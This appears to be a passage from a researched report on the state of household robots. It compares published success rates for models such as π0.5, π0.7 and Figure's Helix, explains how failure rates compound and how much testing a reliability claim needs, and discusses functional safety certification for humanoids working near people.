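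π0.5's headline scores look better than Figure's, but they measure something easier. π0.5 scored 83% on cleaning chores, averaged over subtasks such as putting one object in its proper place. A robot that handled each object with 83% reliability would finish a five-object chore only 39% of the time. The published scores therefore do not show which company's robot is better.

The same experiments give some idea of how much general knowledge helps. Physical Intelligence retrained the model without pictures and text from the web, and separately without recordings from stationary robot arms that the company had placed in many other homes. It tested each version on ordinary cleaning and on moving unfamiliar kinds of objects into a drawer.

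| Training data | Cleaning chores | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without stationary robots in other homes | 57% | 31% |

Web data helped the robot recognize things it had never handled, but made almost no difference to ordinary chores. Recordings from other homes mattered much more in both tests. These results come from one 2025 model, and stronger language and vision models might now contribute more. Still, if household skill depended mainly on general knowledge, removing the web data should have hurt performance the most.

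Physical Intelligence's newest named model, π0.7, came out in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. They gave the robot 14 sequences of three to six instructions, which included tidying, using furniture and cleaning up spills. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than π0.5 had. They also report that success rates often exceed 90% on tasks in the training data but fall to 60–80% on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them.

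One of those tests compared the model with people. Ai and colleagues had recorded plenty of laundry folding on a small two-armed robot, but none on a larger, clumsier industrial one. π0.7 folded shirts on the larger robot with an 80% success rate. Ten expert teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of practice but had never folded shirts with that robot, managed 80.6%. So the software adapted to a new robot body about as well as a skilled person, at least for folding shirts. The people would presumably have done much better with their own hands, which suggests that the robot itself caused many of the failures.

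Variety in the training data seems to matter a great deal for this kind of transfer. When Ai and colleagues removed the fifth of their data with the most varied tasks, the model did substantially worse on new short tasks than when they removed a random fifth.

Figure is betting that more data will also raise its success rate. It pretrained four models on increasing amounts of Index, and the largest model used eight times as much as the smallest. Each doubling of the data made the model better at predicting the robot's next movement. Figure predicted the largest model's error from the smaller runs, and was off by only 0.54% of the total improvement across the four models. But predicting the next movement is not the same as finishing a chore, and nobody has shown how much more data it would take to get from 56% to 90%.

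### Epoch AI's grades

The most systematic outside assessment of household robots, which Rivière and Denain published in February 2026, predates both Helix 2.5 and π0.7. They reviewed public evidence, interviewed roboticists and gave each task one of five grades. At the lowest grade, "early research stage", robots have shown only fragments of the task. At "significant limits in lab", they have shown individual skills under severe constraints, and at "validated in lab", they have shown most of the required abilities with reasonable reliability in controlled settings. "Pilot deployment" requires limited real use, and "production deployment" requires real use with proven economic value.

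None of the six household tasks reached the top two grades.

| Task | Grade, February 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Commercial use on the full range of ordinary clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Consistent success on the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | One robot that does the dishes, the surfaces and the putting away |
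| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Lifting the bag out of an indoor bin and closing it |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Pouring without spills; new plants and rooms |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Complete recipes; learning new ones from a few examples |

Later results fill some of these gaps, but they probably don't justify changing a grade. The strongest new evidence is for tidying. In February, Rivière and Denain found no sign that Figure's tidying worked outside a controlled setting, but it now sometimes works in 30 homes. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* also shows two robots tidying a bedroom in under two minutes, including opening doors and hanging up clothes. However, a company trial is not a pilot deployment, and a robot that clears up all the toys 40% of the time is not ready for one.

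Laundry received its grade partly because an earlier Physical Intelligence model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. The towel results from Figure's trial cover many more homes but a narrower range of laundry. For trash, π0.7 can now replace the bag in a bin, which was part of what was missing, but the full task also includes closing the old bag and carrying it to an outdoor bin. It can also peel vegetables and slice a zucchini, which are useful cooking steps but far less than making a pasta dish requires.

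Robots that move around without handling much are far more advanced than robots that handle objects. They already deliver food in several cities and inspect underwater infrastructure. Rivière and Denain explain that small errors matter less in navigation, since a robot can be 10 centimeters off course when crossing a room but not when reaching for a glass. A robot that only moves around also has no contact forces to manage, and what it learns in simulation carries over better to the real world.

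Warehouse robots that handle objects are already in production use. Amazon's Vulcan, a robotic arm, picks and stows items as different as books and bags of Skittles. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems are more than 99% reliable, so variety among objects does not by itself make a task too hard for robots. But Vulcan does one simple job from a fixed position, in an area without people, and calls for help when it can't handle something. Its engineers could also design the surroundings to suit it, whereas a family will not redesign its kitchen for a robot or retrain the robot after buying new pans.

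Robots' commercial success in warehouses is therefore weak evidence that they will soon succeed in homes. It is equally weak evidence that they have general intelligence, because a well-designed warehouse removes most situations that would require it.

### Tests by outsiders

Figure, Physical Intelligence and Sunday all tested their own robots. The results may still be accurate, and Figure published unflattering numbers. 爱范儿 also describes Figure's evaluation as blind, which should reduce bias in the comparison between the two models. But Figure chose the chores, the homes and the time limits, and a company can pick chores that suit its robot without misreporting anything.

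Independent tests of robots are expensive, and simulation can reduce the cost. Rivière and Denain report that the Toyota Research Institute ran 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation to compare a pretrained model with models trained for single tasks. The pretrained model did at least as well on nearly every task. But Toyota was also testing its own model, and most of the trials were simulated.

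itcanthink's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes RoboArena as a community-run service to which developers submit their models. Volunteers compare the models in pairs, and the results determine each model's rating, as in chess. This makes good use of a limited number of trials, and developers find it harder to prepare for tasks that many different people choose. But the rating only ranks models against each other, so the top model could still drop half the plates it picks up.

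RoboArena has also had trouble with people gaming it. According to itcanthink's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams volunteered to assess models but often did not complete all their assigned evaluations. A team that can choose which results to submit can influence the ranking.

*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports the worst result, a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks. That is twice the failure rate in Figure's trial, but the two numbers can both be right. Figure picked three chores and trained a version of its model for each, whereas a broad list of household tasks will include many that robots can barely attempt. Any such average depends heavily on which tasks are on the list and whether the robots are real or simulated. Figure's 56% success rate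 on three chores therefore doesn't mean that its robots can do 56% of housework.

### Where transfer still fails

New rooms now seem to be a smaller problem than new kinds of task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that its model can do some short tasks for which nobody deliberately collected robot data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press or scooping rice into a cooker. Ai and colleagues say they can't be sure these tasks are new, because their dataset is so large that similar movements may appear in it under another label. Longer tasks are harder. The paper also reports that when engineers asked the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts, did part of the job and never finished.

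The robot did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". After several of these sessions, the engineers used the instructions to train a network that chooses the next step. The robot could then work alone about as well as it had with the coach, and nobody had to demonstrate the movements by teleoperation. It could already make most of the movements needed for this appliance but could not plan how to combine them, and better general AI could plausibly help with that.

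The air fryer was somewhat familiar, however, because after a long search the company found two training episodes in which a robot moved an air fryer's basket, as well as related data from another laboratory. Spoken advice would help less if an appliance needed movements that the robot had never learned, as one with an unusual latch or a touch-sensitive panel might. In February, Rivière and Denain found that, apart from simple actions like closing a microwave, robots had used few kitchen appliances other than dishwashers.

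Habits from training also get in the way. If every recording shows a robot putting dishes in one bin and trash in another, the model may do the same whatever its instructions are. Ai and colleagues tested this by asking for the reverse. π0.7 did much better than older models. But to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the opposite of what its training data showed, it needed a second AI model to generate pictures of the intended result. Many households have their own way of arranging things, so a useful robot will often have to depart from the usual routine.

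Changes in the objects are the least tested part of the problem. Figure varied the fabrics, creases and starting mess, a real advance on earlier demonstrations, but did not specifically test its robot on a soaked towel or a toy stuck under a sofa cushion. Nobody has yet shown that robots can clean dishes with different amounts of dried food on them. Physical Intelligence has shown a robot cleaning a greasy pan, but did not claim that this worked in a home outside the training data. A language model can easily generate the advice to soak a pan to loosen dried egg, but a robot also has to scrub hard enough to remove the egg and detect when the pan is clean.

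## How reliability is measured, raised and proved

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household tests for humanoid robots and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence's robots completed 11 of them within about three months, including washing windows and spreading peanut butter, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. But Rivière and Denain put the company's average success rate on these tests at around 52%. Holson now considers reliability and safety the biggest remaining bottleneck.

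### Success rates and time between failures

Small failure rates compound, as they did over the 61 actions of the dishwasher job. If a chore has n independent steps and the robot succeeds at each with probability p, its chance of finishing the chore is pⁿ. At 99% per step, it would finish a ten-step chore about 90% of the time. To finish that chore 99% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

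A household also gives its robot many tasks. At 20 tasks a day, a robot with a 99% success rate per task fails every 5 days on average, and one with a 99.9% success rate fails every 50 days. At the 56% that Figure measured in unfamiliar homes, the household would see almost nine failures a day. Engineers call the average operating time from one failure to the next the mean time between failures. In days, it is

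1 / (tasks per day × failure rate per task)

The formula means that a robot needs a higher success rate if it does more tasks a day, as a general-purpose robot would. A machine that only empties the dishwasher once a day could succeed 99% of the time and still average 100 days between failures. A robot that does 20 tasks a day would need a success rate of 99.95% to match it.

Measured reliability also depends on what the developer counts. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reports that six humanoids from the Chinese company AGIBOT staffed a working convenience store in Shanghai for 24 hours on November 2 and 3, 2026. According to Neely's *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (2026), the robots handled 1,730 tasks, but one could not cope with stocking shelves, and another left the store after it could not get around a full rubbish bin. Even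 if nothing else went wrong, the failure rate is about 0.1% when counted by task (two in 1,730) and 33% when counted by robot (two in six). The second figure is closer to what the owner of one robot would care about.

Failures also differ from interventions. In 2025 the company Dyna Robotics ran its DYNA-1 model on a pair of fixed arms for 24 hours, folding napkins with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. Published counts range from more than 700 napkins to more than 850, so the robot folded four or five badly. Its mean time between failures was about five hours, while its time between interventions was at least 24 hours. The run could continue because a badly folded napkin does not get in the way of the next one.

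Some robots work long hours only because people keep helping them. Loki Robotics reports running cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts for more than six months, but notes that many unusual situations required teleoperation. Physical Intelligence (2026) reports that a robot controlled by its model packed orders for a full shift at "96.4% autonomy" at a customer of the robot maker Ultra. If that is a share of time and the shift lasted eight hours, people were in control for about 17 minutes. That may be fine for a warehouse with a remote support team. The cost of a household robot includes the price of such help.

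AGIBOT has proposed a measure that would reveal this kind of help. O’Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, describes it as the number of active robots multiplied by the hours they work autonomously and by their output compared with a person's. O’Shei points out that total powered-on time can hide interventions, resets and pauses for overheated motors. AGIBOT's measure is better than counting robots shipped, but it is still an average of useful work, so a robot that breaks a glass every evening could score well.

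### Recovery and clustered failures

The pⁿ formula leaves out recovery. Suppose each try at a step succeeds with probability p, and after a failed try the robot has a probability r of noticing the mistake and getting back into position for another try. The step then succeeds eventually with probability

s = p / (1 − r(1 − p))

This makes a large difference over ten steps:

| Robot | Each try succeeds | Failed tries it can repair | Ten-step chore succeeds |
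|---|---|---|---|
| Precise, never recovers | 99% | 0% | 90% |
| Clumsy, never recovers | 90% | 0% | 35% |
| Clumsy, usually recovers | 90% | 95% | 95% |

A clumsy robot that can repair its mistakes is better than one that makes a tenth as many but cannot repair any. Repairs take time, however. When Physical Intelligence tested its π\*0.6 model on assembling cardboard boxes, the robot had ten minutes per box, and most failures happened because time ran out. With more time, it might have finished some of those boxes, which would be good enough for an owner who was out all afternoon.

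More general ability seems most likely to improve reliability by helping robots recover from mistakes, since a robot can make more kinds of mistakes than anyone can record in advance. Generalist's *GEN-1* describes a robot that knocked a washer out of position in its grip while packing car parts. The robot could put the washer down and pick it up again, push it partly into its slot to get a better hold, or use its other hand. The company says these recoveries were well outside the training data. But the developer chose these examples, and they do not show how often the robot recovered.

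Failures are also not independent when they share a cause. Holson warns that a skill that works in the laboratory might not work with "a different table with different lighting" or a different sock. An average success rate of 99% could mean that the robot fails 1% of the time in every home, or that it always works in 99 homes out of 100 and never works in the last one, perhaps because of a glossy black countertop.

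Failures can also build up over time. *Dyna Robotics unveils ‘breakthrough in robust, real-world embodied AI’* (Allinson, 2025) reports that Dyna's earlier models worked well at first but typically lost stability after an hour or two and needed a person to correct them. Testing a robot in separate attempts can miss this problem, because people tidy the scene before each one. In a home, any mess the robot makes during one job may still be there when it starts the next. A long run without resets is therefore a better test of whether the robot can keep working than the same number of fresh attempts.

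### Failures of different severity

Most published success rates treat failures alike, although dropping a glass or scalding a child is worse than leaving the laundry unfolded. In Physical Intelligence's espresso test, for example, the robot failed if it took longer than 200 seconds, dropped the portafilter or spilled the coffee. A combined score is reasonable for comparing two versions of a model, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether the robot is safe to leave alone with hot drinks.

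Each kind of failure needs its own target. The limits in the table are only illustrative and assume a household that gives its robot 20 tasks a day, or 7,300 a year.

| Failure | Tolerable frequency in one home | Required rate per task |
|---|---|---|
| Task left undone | Once a week | Below 1 in 140 |
| Something broken | Once a year | Below 1 in 7,300 |
| Injury that needs a doctor | Once in 1,000 years | Below 1 in 7.3 million |

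The first target is a success rate of 99.3%, which robots already reach on some narrow jobs. The last target is about 50,000 times stricter but might still be too lax, because it would allow 1,000 injuries a year with a million such robots in use. Regulators and standards bodies have their own methods for setting permitted rates of dangerous failures.

Improving one of these rates can make another worse. A robot that stops and asks for help whenever a stack of plates looks unsteady will break fewer plates but leave more tasks undone, so its overall success rate may fall even though most families would prefer it. A more resourceful robot may complete more tasks but also do more harm. Generalist reports that its model sometimes reaches for falling objects without having been specifically trained to, and warns that such behavior can be "a liability" as well as a strength. A robot that usefully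 catches a falling phone could also lunge for a falling knife and injure a child nearby.

The harm a failure does also depends on whether anyone notices it. If the robot stops halfway through the dishes and sends its owner a message, little harm is done. If it wrongly records the freezer as closed and moves on to the next job, the food may thaw before anybody comes home. Neely advises buyers to ask for the log of exceptions instead of the highlight video, and to find out how often a machine stops, what it does then and who notices. For a household robot, those answers would be more useful than a more precise success rate.

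### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose a robot has completed n tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is q and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n

To show that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, its developer therefore needs about 30,000 tasks without a failure. One robot doing 20 tasks a day would take just over four years. If it failed once, the developer would need about 47,000 tasks in total to support the same claim.

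The 3/n rule applies to the long, unbroken runs that companies now publish. GEN-1 folded T-shirts 86 times in a row without an intervention, so its true intervention rate could still be as high as 3.5%. A robot that needed help with 1% of shirts would manage a streak that long about 42% of the time. The upper bound is 1.5% for a run of more than 200 robot vacuum cleaners serviced, and 0.17% for 1,800 rounds of packing blocks. Only the block-packing run is long enough to show that the rate is clearly below 1%. These bounds are too low if the company ran several sessions and published only the best one.

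Severe failures are much harder to rule out. Demonstrating the injury target in the table above would take about 22 million tasks without an injury, or a year of use in 3,000 households. Dyna's robots have folded more than 200,000 towels for customers, one of the largest published records for a robot that handles cloth. If none of those folds had hurt anyone, the injury rate would be below about 1 in 67,000 folds by the 3/n rule. At 20 tasks a day, each home could still have an injury about every nine years.

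The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that the robot stays the same. Thirty thousand successful folds in one laundry are almost no evidence that a robot can fold duvets, and repeated attempts in one home are weaker evidence than the same number spread over many homes. A software update can invalidate the results of even a well-designed test. When engineers retrain a neural network, they change the numbers that produce all its movements, so improving one skill can damage another. Physical Intelligence saw a mild version of this when its robot assembled fewer boxes per hour after one round of practice than before. Its output doubled only after the second round. A developer who updates the model every month may never collect 30,000 trials of any one version.

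Developers can reduce the burden of testing by repeating a standard set of tests after each update, using simulation to look for new faults, or keeping a separate safety system unchanged while they retrain the rest. They can also limit the robot's strength so that fewer of its mistakes can injure anyone. A large fleet helps too, since 1,000 robots would complete 30,000 tasks in a day and a half. But people have to let those robots into their homes before there is evidence that they are reliable. Developers of self-driving cars had the same problem when they tried to accumulate enough test mileage.

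Better AI could greatly reduce a robot's failure rate without making the lower rate much quicker to prove. The developer of a perfect robot would still need to test it on the 30,000 tasks, or provide some other convincing evidence, because a robot that fails once in 5,000 tasks would probably also complete the first few hundred without failing.

### Practice on one task at a time

Physical Intelligence's work on π\*0.6, a model that learns from its own attempts and from experts' corrections, is one of the best-documented efforts to raise reliability. The company tested the model on making double espressos, folding laundry and assembling boxes for a factory. It reports that on the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled successes per hour and cut the failure rate roughly in half. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except folding varied laundry, which the company measured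 on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. In longer demonstrations, the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

Halving the failure rate is valuable, but a robot that fails 10% of the time would have to do it almost seven times to reach 0.1%. Each halving will probably take more practice than the last, because failures to learn from become rarer. In each round of box assembly, the robot made 600 attempts alone and another 360 with an expert ready to correct it. Those 960 attempts would include about 96 failures at a 10% failure rate, but only about one at 0.1%.

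Engineers can get around this by deliberately setting up the failures. In one experiment, they laid an orange T-shirt on the table in a position that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time, without any new demonstrations or corrections. This works well for known mistakes but helps less with the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common, because someone has to discover a problem before engineers can stage it.

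Physical Intelligence achieved these gains largely by training a separate version of its general model for each task, and people still had to judge the attempts and reset the scene. A family could not do this for every chore. It is unclear whether a single model that had to do everything would improve as much.

Results from the company's next model, π0.7, suggest that much of it can. Ai and colleagues found that it roughly matched the π\*0.6 specialists on their own tasks, without further training for each task, and finished more laundry and boxes per hour. But π0.7 was trained partly on recordings of the specialists. A version trained without the recordings of robots acting autonomously during tests did worse on all these tasks. A general model can store the results of practice on many narrow tasks, but in this case people had to organize that practice first.

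Many of those recordings showed slow work or mistakes, which a model trained only to imitate them would copy. Ai and colleagues labelled each recording with its speed, its quality and whether it contained a mistake. When the robot works, its instructions specify the highest quality and no mistakes. A version trained without these labels performed worse, so a large part of the benefit came from labelling which examples were good.

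Another successor, Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), goes further toward specialization. Its robots practice only the hardest moment of a task, such as lining up a screwdriver with a tiny screw. The large model proposes a movement, and a much smaller network learns to adjust it after each attempt. This made the most precise stages up to three times faster. For plugging in a network cable, the robot needed 15 minutes of practice data, which took two hours to collect because of resets and other delays. Half of its final attempts were faster than any of the human teleoperators' demonstrations.

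A robot might one day use the same method to learn to open an awkward dishwasher latch in its owner's kitchen. It would need to recognize that the latch was the problem, judge its own attempts and practice without breaking anything. The first two probably depend more on general understanding than the practice does.

Robots at customers' sites have improved through both better general models and data that closely matches the job. Weave, which builds laundry-folding robots, used Physical Intelligence's models in a San Francisco laundromat. Moving from π0.5 to the more capable π0.6 increased the share of time the robot worked without human help. Adding recordings from Weave's own robots to the pretraining data then halved interventions per load and reduced repeated missed grasps by 42%.

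### Napkins, towels and warehouse boxes

Dyna began working towards its 24-hour run by choosing one repetitive job, folding napkins. The robot had to separate each napkin from the pile and recover when it pulled out several at once. Allinson reports that the company trained a reward model, a network that scores the robot's progress in detail, and used the scores to help the robot explore, notice errors and correct them. The robot first ran autonomously for eight hours, then for 24 hours at a low speed, and finally for 24 hours at 60% of a person's speed.

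This was partly a gain in generality, since the robot also folded napkins at a customer's site where it had never trained. But its arms stayed in one place and the objects were nearly identical, as they are in Dyna's commercial work. Rivière and Denain report that Dyna's robot folded 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% met the quality standard. heise online reports that Dyna's machines run up to 16 hours a day in hotels, laundries and other businesses.

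A 1% rejection rate on 200,000 towels is 2,000 rejects, or about 22 a day. That is manageable in a laundry because a worker can refold a towel in seconds. At 99% per towel, a robot would finish Figure's four-towel chore far more often than Figure's own robot did in unfamiliar homes, where it succeeded 62% of the time. Dyna and Figure used different robots and standards, so the comparison is rough, but much of the gap is probably because Dyna's robot does not have to walk around a house, find a flat surface or cope with a stranger's bedroom lighting.

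Warehouse robots have gone further in the same direction. Rivière and Denain say the picking systems that roboticists rated above 99% may even reach 99.9%. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots, which unload boxes from trucks and containers, have handled more than 50 million boxes and now move about 800,000 a week, according to *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). At that volume, a 99.9% success rate would mean about 800 failures a week, and 99% would mean about 8,000. Customers can accept this because boxes are sturdy and staff are nearby. An employee also has to bring Stretch to the right place before it can start.

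As with Amazon's Vulcan, much of this reliability comes from controlling conditions in the building. Each restriction on people, objects and surroundings removes some of the rare situations the robot's software would otherwise have to handle.

Factory humanoids seem to be following the same path. *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) reports that the success rate of Xiaomi's robots rose from 90.2% in March 2026 to 98% by July, so their failure rate fell to about a fifth of what it was in four months. Two of the robots later sorted parts for eight hours with no reported malfunction, but Neely notes that Xiaomi would not say how many parts they sorted. Without that number, nobody can apply the 3/n rule or tell whether the robots were fast enough to be useful.

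### Reliability from broader training

The strongest evidence that generality can raise reliability comes from Generalist. The company pretrained its models on recordings of people wearing small sensing devices while doing physical activities, then trained the models on about one hour of robot data for each task. Models without pretraining succeeded 19% of the time on average. The pretrained GEN-0 succeeded 64% of the time, and its successor, GEN-1, reached 99%.

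| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Fold a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Pack a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The step from 19% to 64% is easier to interpret, because the main difference was whether the model had first learned from people doing other things. GEN-1 had more data and computing power than GEN-0, but it was also trained with reinforcement learning and used new techniques while running. Those additions may account for much of the last step. The tasks were also narrow, and Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 did not reach 99% on everything the company tried. In effect, broad experience made it much easier for the model to become reliable at one narrow job.

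LeRobot's *Unfolding Robotics* describes an open project in which a two-armed robot learned to fold a random T-shirt with 90% success from about 131 hours of demonstrations, collected on eight robots. By comparison, GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data for each of its tasks, though the shirts and the scoring differed.

With less training on the task, success rates are still much lower. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average of 59% on short tasks after the model had seen one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. Five minutes of data per task raised the average to 83%. Learning from one brief example is a striking kind of generality, and close to what an owner would want when showing a robot where the colander goes. But at 83%, a robot doing 20 tasks a day would fail at more than three of them.

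More data may close the gap. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained its newer model, DYNA-2, on more than a million hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint, and says performance improves smoothly with every added hour. In Holson's experience, each step toward generalization takes about ten times as much data as the last. If that also holds for video of people, later steps could take decades. Figure's Index dataset grows by roughly 18 million hours a year. At that rate, collecting 10 million hours would take about half a year, 100 million more than five years, and a billion more than fifty.

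## Safety certification for robots that work near people

A robot that folds towels for a year without a mistake could still fail to get a safety certificate. To certify a machine, an assessor, or in some cases the manufacturer, checks evidence about its hazards against a standard or a law. A high success rate is only a small part of that evidence. The assessor also needs to know how badly the robot could hurt someone when it fails, and whether a reliable safeguard would prevent that.

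### Hazards in a home

The average humanoid robot model is 163 centimeters tall and weighs 66 kilograms, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE. Of the makers in the report's database, only 1X and Clone avoid a hard outer shell. Prather and Keller warn that a robot that loses its balance could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath.

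If a robot of average size tips over like a rigid pole of length L and mass m, its head hits the floor at √(3gL), or about 6.9 meters per second (25 km/h), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The fall releases mgL/2, or about 530 joules, the energy a 5-kilogram weight gains by falling almost 11 meters. These figures are close to a worst case, because a real robot would probably buckle at the knees and hips, and a person would rarely take the full impact.

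A robot also stores energy while it stands still. Its battery can catch fire, and a raised arm holding a pot of soup can drop if a motor loses power. Its joints can pinch fingers, and a moving arm can press someone against a counter.

A robot can cause harm without malfunctioning. Suppose its owner asks it to take a pan off the stove. The robot sets the pan down gently, where it planned to, with the hot handle sticking out over the edge of the counter at a toddler's height. The motors, sensors and grip all worked, and a speed and force monitor would not have triggered.

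Anyone who hacked a networked robot could cause these harms on purpose. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less attention to cybersecurity, standards or social effects.

### Why cutting the power can cause an accident

When something goes wrong with a factory robot arm, the standard response is to cut its power. Brakes lock the joints, and the arm stays where it is, bolted to the floor. A dynamically stable robot stays upright only by constantly balancing, so it falls over when its power is cut. Starting from a lean of 5 degrees, the rigid pole in the calculation above would hit the floor in about 1.2 seconds, which gives a parent little time to pull a child away.

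Engineers therefore use a gentler stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes a "Category 1" stop on Agility's warehouse humanoid, Digit. The motors lose power only after the robot has slowed down.

Letting the robot reach a stable position before it shuts down works for an ordinary emergency stop, such as when a worker presses the button. But until then, its balance software, sensors, motors and battery all have to keep working. They become part of the safety system, and if the emergency began with a fault in one of them, the robot may fall anyway.

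On September 15, 2026, Agility unveiled a new humanoid designed to work close to people (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). The robot drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner (Tangermann, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, 2026). Kneeling before anything has failed is sensible because a later loss of power then does less harm. But the robot needs power and a working controller to kneel. In a narrow kitchen, it might also spend much of its time kneeling.

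### Functional safety step by step

Functional safety is the engineering discipline of showing that safety functions, such as stopping the machine, work when needed. It begins with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways the machine could hurt someone. One entry for a household robot might be "arm crushes a person against the counter".

Next, the engineers define a safety function that would prevent the injury. The function must be specific enough to test. For the crushing hazard, it might be to stop the arm if it meets more than a set force while a person is within 50 centimeters.

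They then decide how dependable the function must be. ISO 13849-1, a widely used standard for machine controls, grades safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e. The required level depends on how serious the injury would be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way. For serious injuries, the answers combine like this:

| Exposure to the hazard | Could the person avoid it? | Required level |
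|---|---|---|
| Rare or brief | Yes | c |
| Rare or brief | Hardly | d |
| Frequent or long | Yes | d |
| Frequent or long | Hardly | e |

An adult can usually step away from a slow arm, which would put the crushing hazard at level d. A toddler or a frail person may not be able to, so the same arm could need level e in their home.

Level d permits a chance of dangerous failure between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1 million per hour. heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* gives the same range. Level e is ten times stricter. A dangerous failure means that the safety function has stopped working, and it leads to an injury only if someone needs the function at that moment. For a robot that runs four hours a day, level d means an average of one such failure every 685 to 6,850 years. A million of these robots would have between 146 and 1,460 such failures a year.

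Finally, the engineers produce evidence that the function meets its level. For hardware, they can calculate much of it. Suppose that either of two separate circuits can stop the arm. Each fails dangerously at a rate λ of once in 100,000 hours, the robot tests both every T = 24 hours, and a share β = 2% of failures disable both circuits at once, perhaps because they overheat together. The rate at which the robot loses both is approximately

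βλ + ((1 − β)λ)²T ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

That is within level d, although each circuit alone would be far too unreliable. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared failures. The standard's full method also accounts for the circuit design and how many faults the self-tests detect.

Conventional safety software does not wear out, so engineers support it with written requirements, code reviews and tests of each requirement. According to heise, Digit's safety controller provides functions at level d. The rating covers only those functions, not everything the robot might do with its arms.

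### Why a learned controller is hard to rate

A neural network has no list of written requirements that a reviewer could check against its billions of parameters. It also fails differently from a circuit, which can wear out. If a network that detects people misses a child under a patterned blanket, it will probably miss the same child again the next time.

The failure rate therefore depends on the home as well as on the network. If people come near the robot ten times an hour, a detector that is the only safeguard must miss no more than one approach in 10 million to meet the looser limit of level d. Nobody can state the probability of a miss for homes in general without knowing how often difficult cases occur, such as a child hiding under a blanket.

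Adding a second detector helps much less than adding a second circuit. Two copies of the same network share every blind spot, so β is 1 for those failures. Two different networks trained on similar pictures may still share many blind spots. Testing could in principle establish a failure rate, but the 3/n rule would require about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, and the count may have to start again after retraining.

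Some companies think they can overcome the difficulty of certifying learned software. Nvidia argues that "AI-driven safety is the key" and sells Halos for Robotics, a platform that combines AI computing with safety functions. Agility is building Halos into the system its Digit robot uses to detect people, and has joined Nvidia's inspection lab. If that system were certified at performance level d for use in ordinary homes, it would be strong evidence that learned software can perform a safety function. Joining the lab is only a step toward certification, and Digit works in industrial buildings, not homes.

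### Designs that depend less on the software

A designer can avoid part of the problem by building a robot that does little damage when its software is wrong. A soft robot of average height but half the average weight would release half as much energy in a fall, about 260 joules, and its padding would spread the force. But that could still injure a baby, and padding wouldn't prevent burns if the robot spilled boiling water it was carrying.

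Limits on speed and force reduce the harm from collisions. China's first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on April 1, 2027, suggest a top speed of 0.5 meters per second near people, according to 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026). At that speed, a 66-kilogram robot has about 8 joules of kinetic energy, a quarter of what it has at 1 meter per second, but it would still release about 530 joules if it fell over.

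Force limits also conflict with useful work. The Chinese standards recommend that robots built for heavy tasks be able to move at least 15 kilograms. Holding that weight takes about 150 newtons of force, and the robot could press on a hand just as hard. A knife can cut skin with a small fraction of that force. Prather and Keller add that helping an elderly person out of bed, which requires the robot to hold someone, goes beyond the current standard for robots that work alongside people.

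Another common solution is a separate, simple safety layer, made up of a small controller and a few dependable sensors, that can override the main software. Agility Robotics added this layer to Digit gradually. Its *Built for the Real World* says that the third-generation robot's only functional safety feature was a remote emergency stop. A simple layer suits a warehouse, where the robot can stop whenever someone approaches. In a family's flat, the robot could work while everyone was out but would hardly ever move while people were home. The layer also has no information about pans or toddlers, so it cannot prevent the accident with the handle.

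A wide, wheeled base largely solves the power-off problem, because the robot stays upright when someone switches it off. However, the robot cannot climb stairs, it can still tip if it reaches too far with a heavy load, and the base does not make its arms any less dangerous.

The maker can also forbid tasks such as using stoves, handling knives and lifting people. This is easy and probably effective for a robot that only does laundry. But a robot that unloads the dishwasher has to recognize a knife among the spoons to avoid touching it, which again relies on learned perception. Owners will also ignore some of the rules, and standards normally call for manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse.

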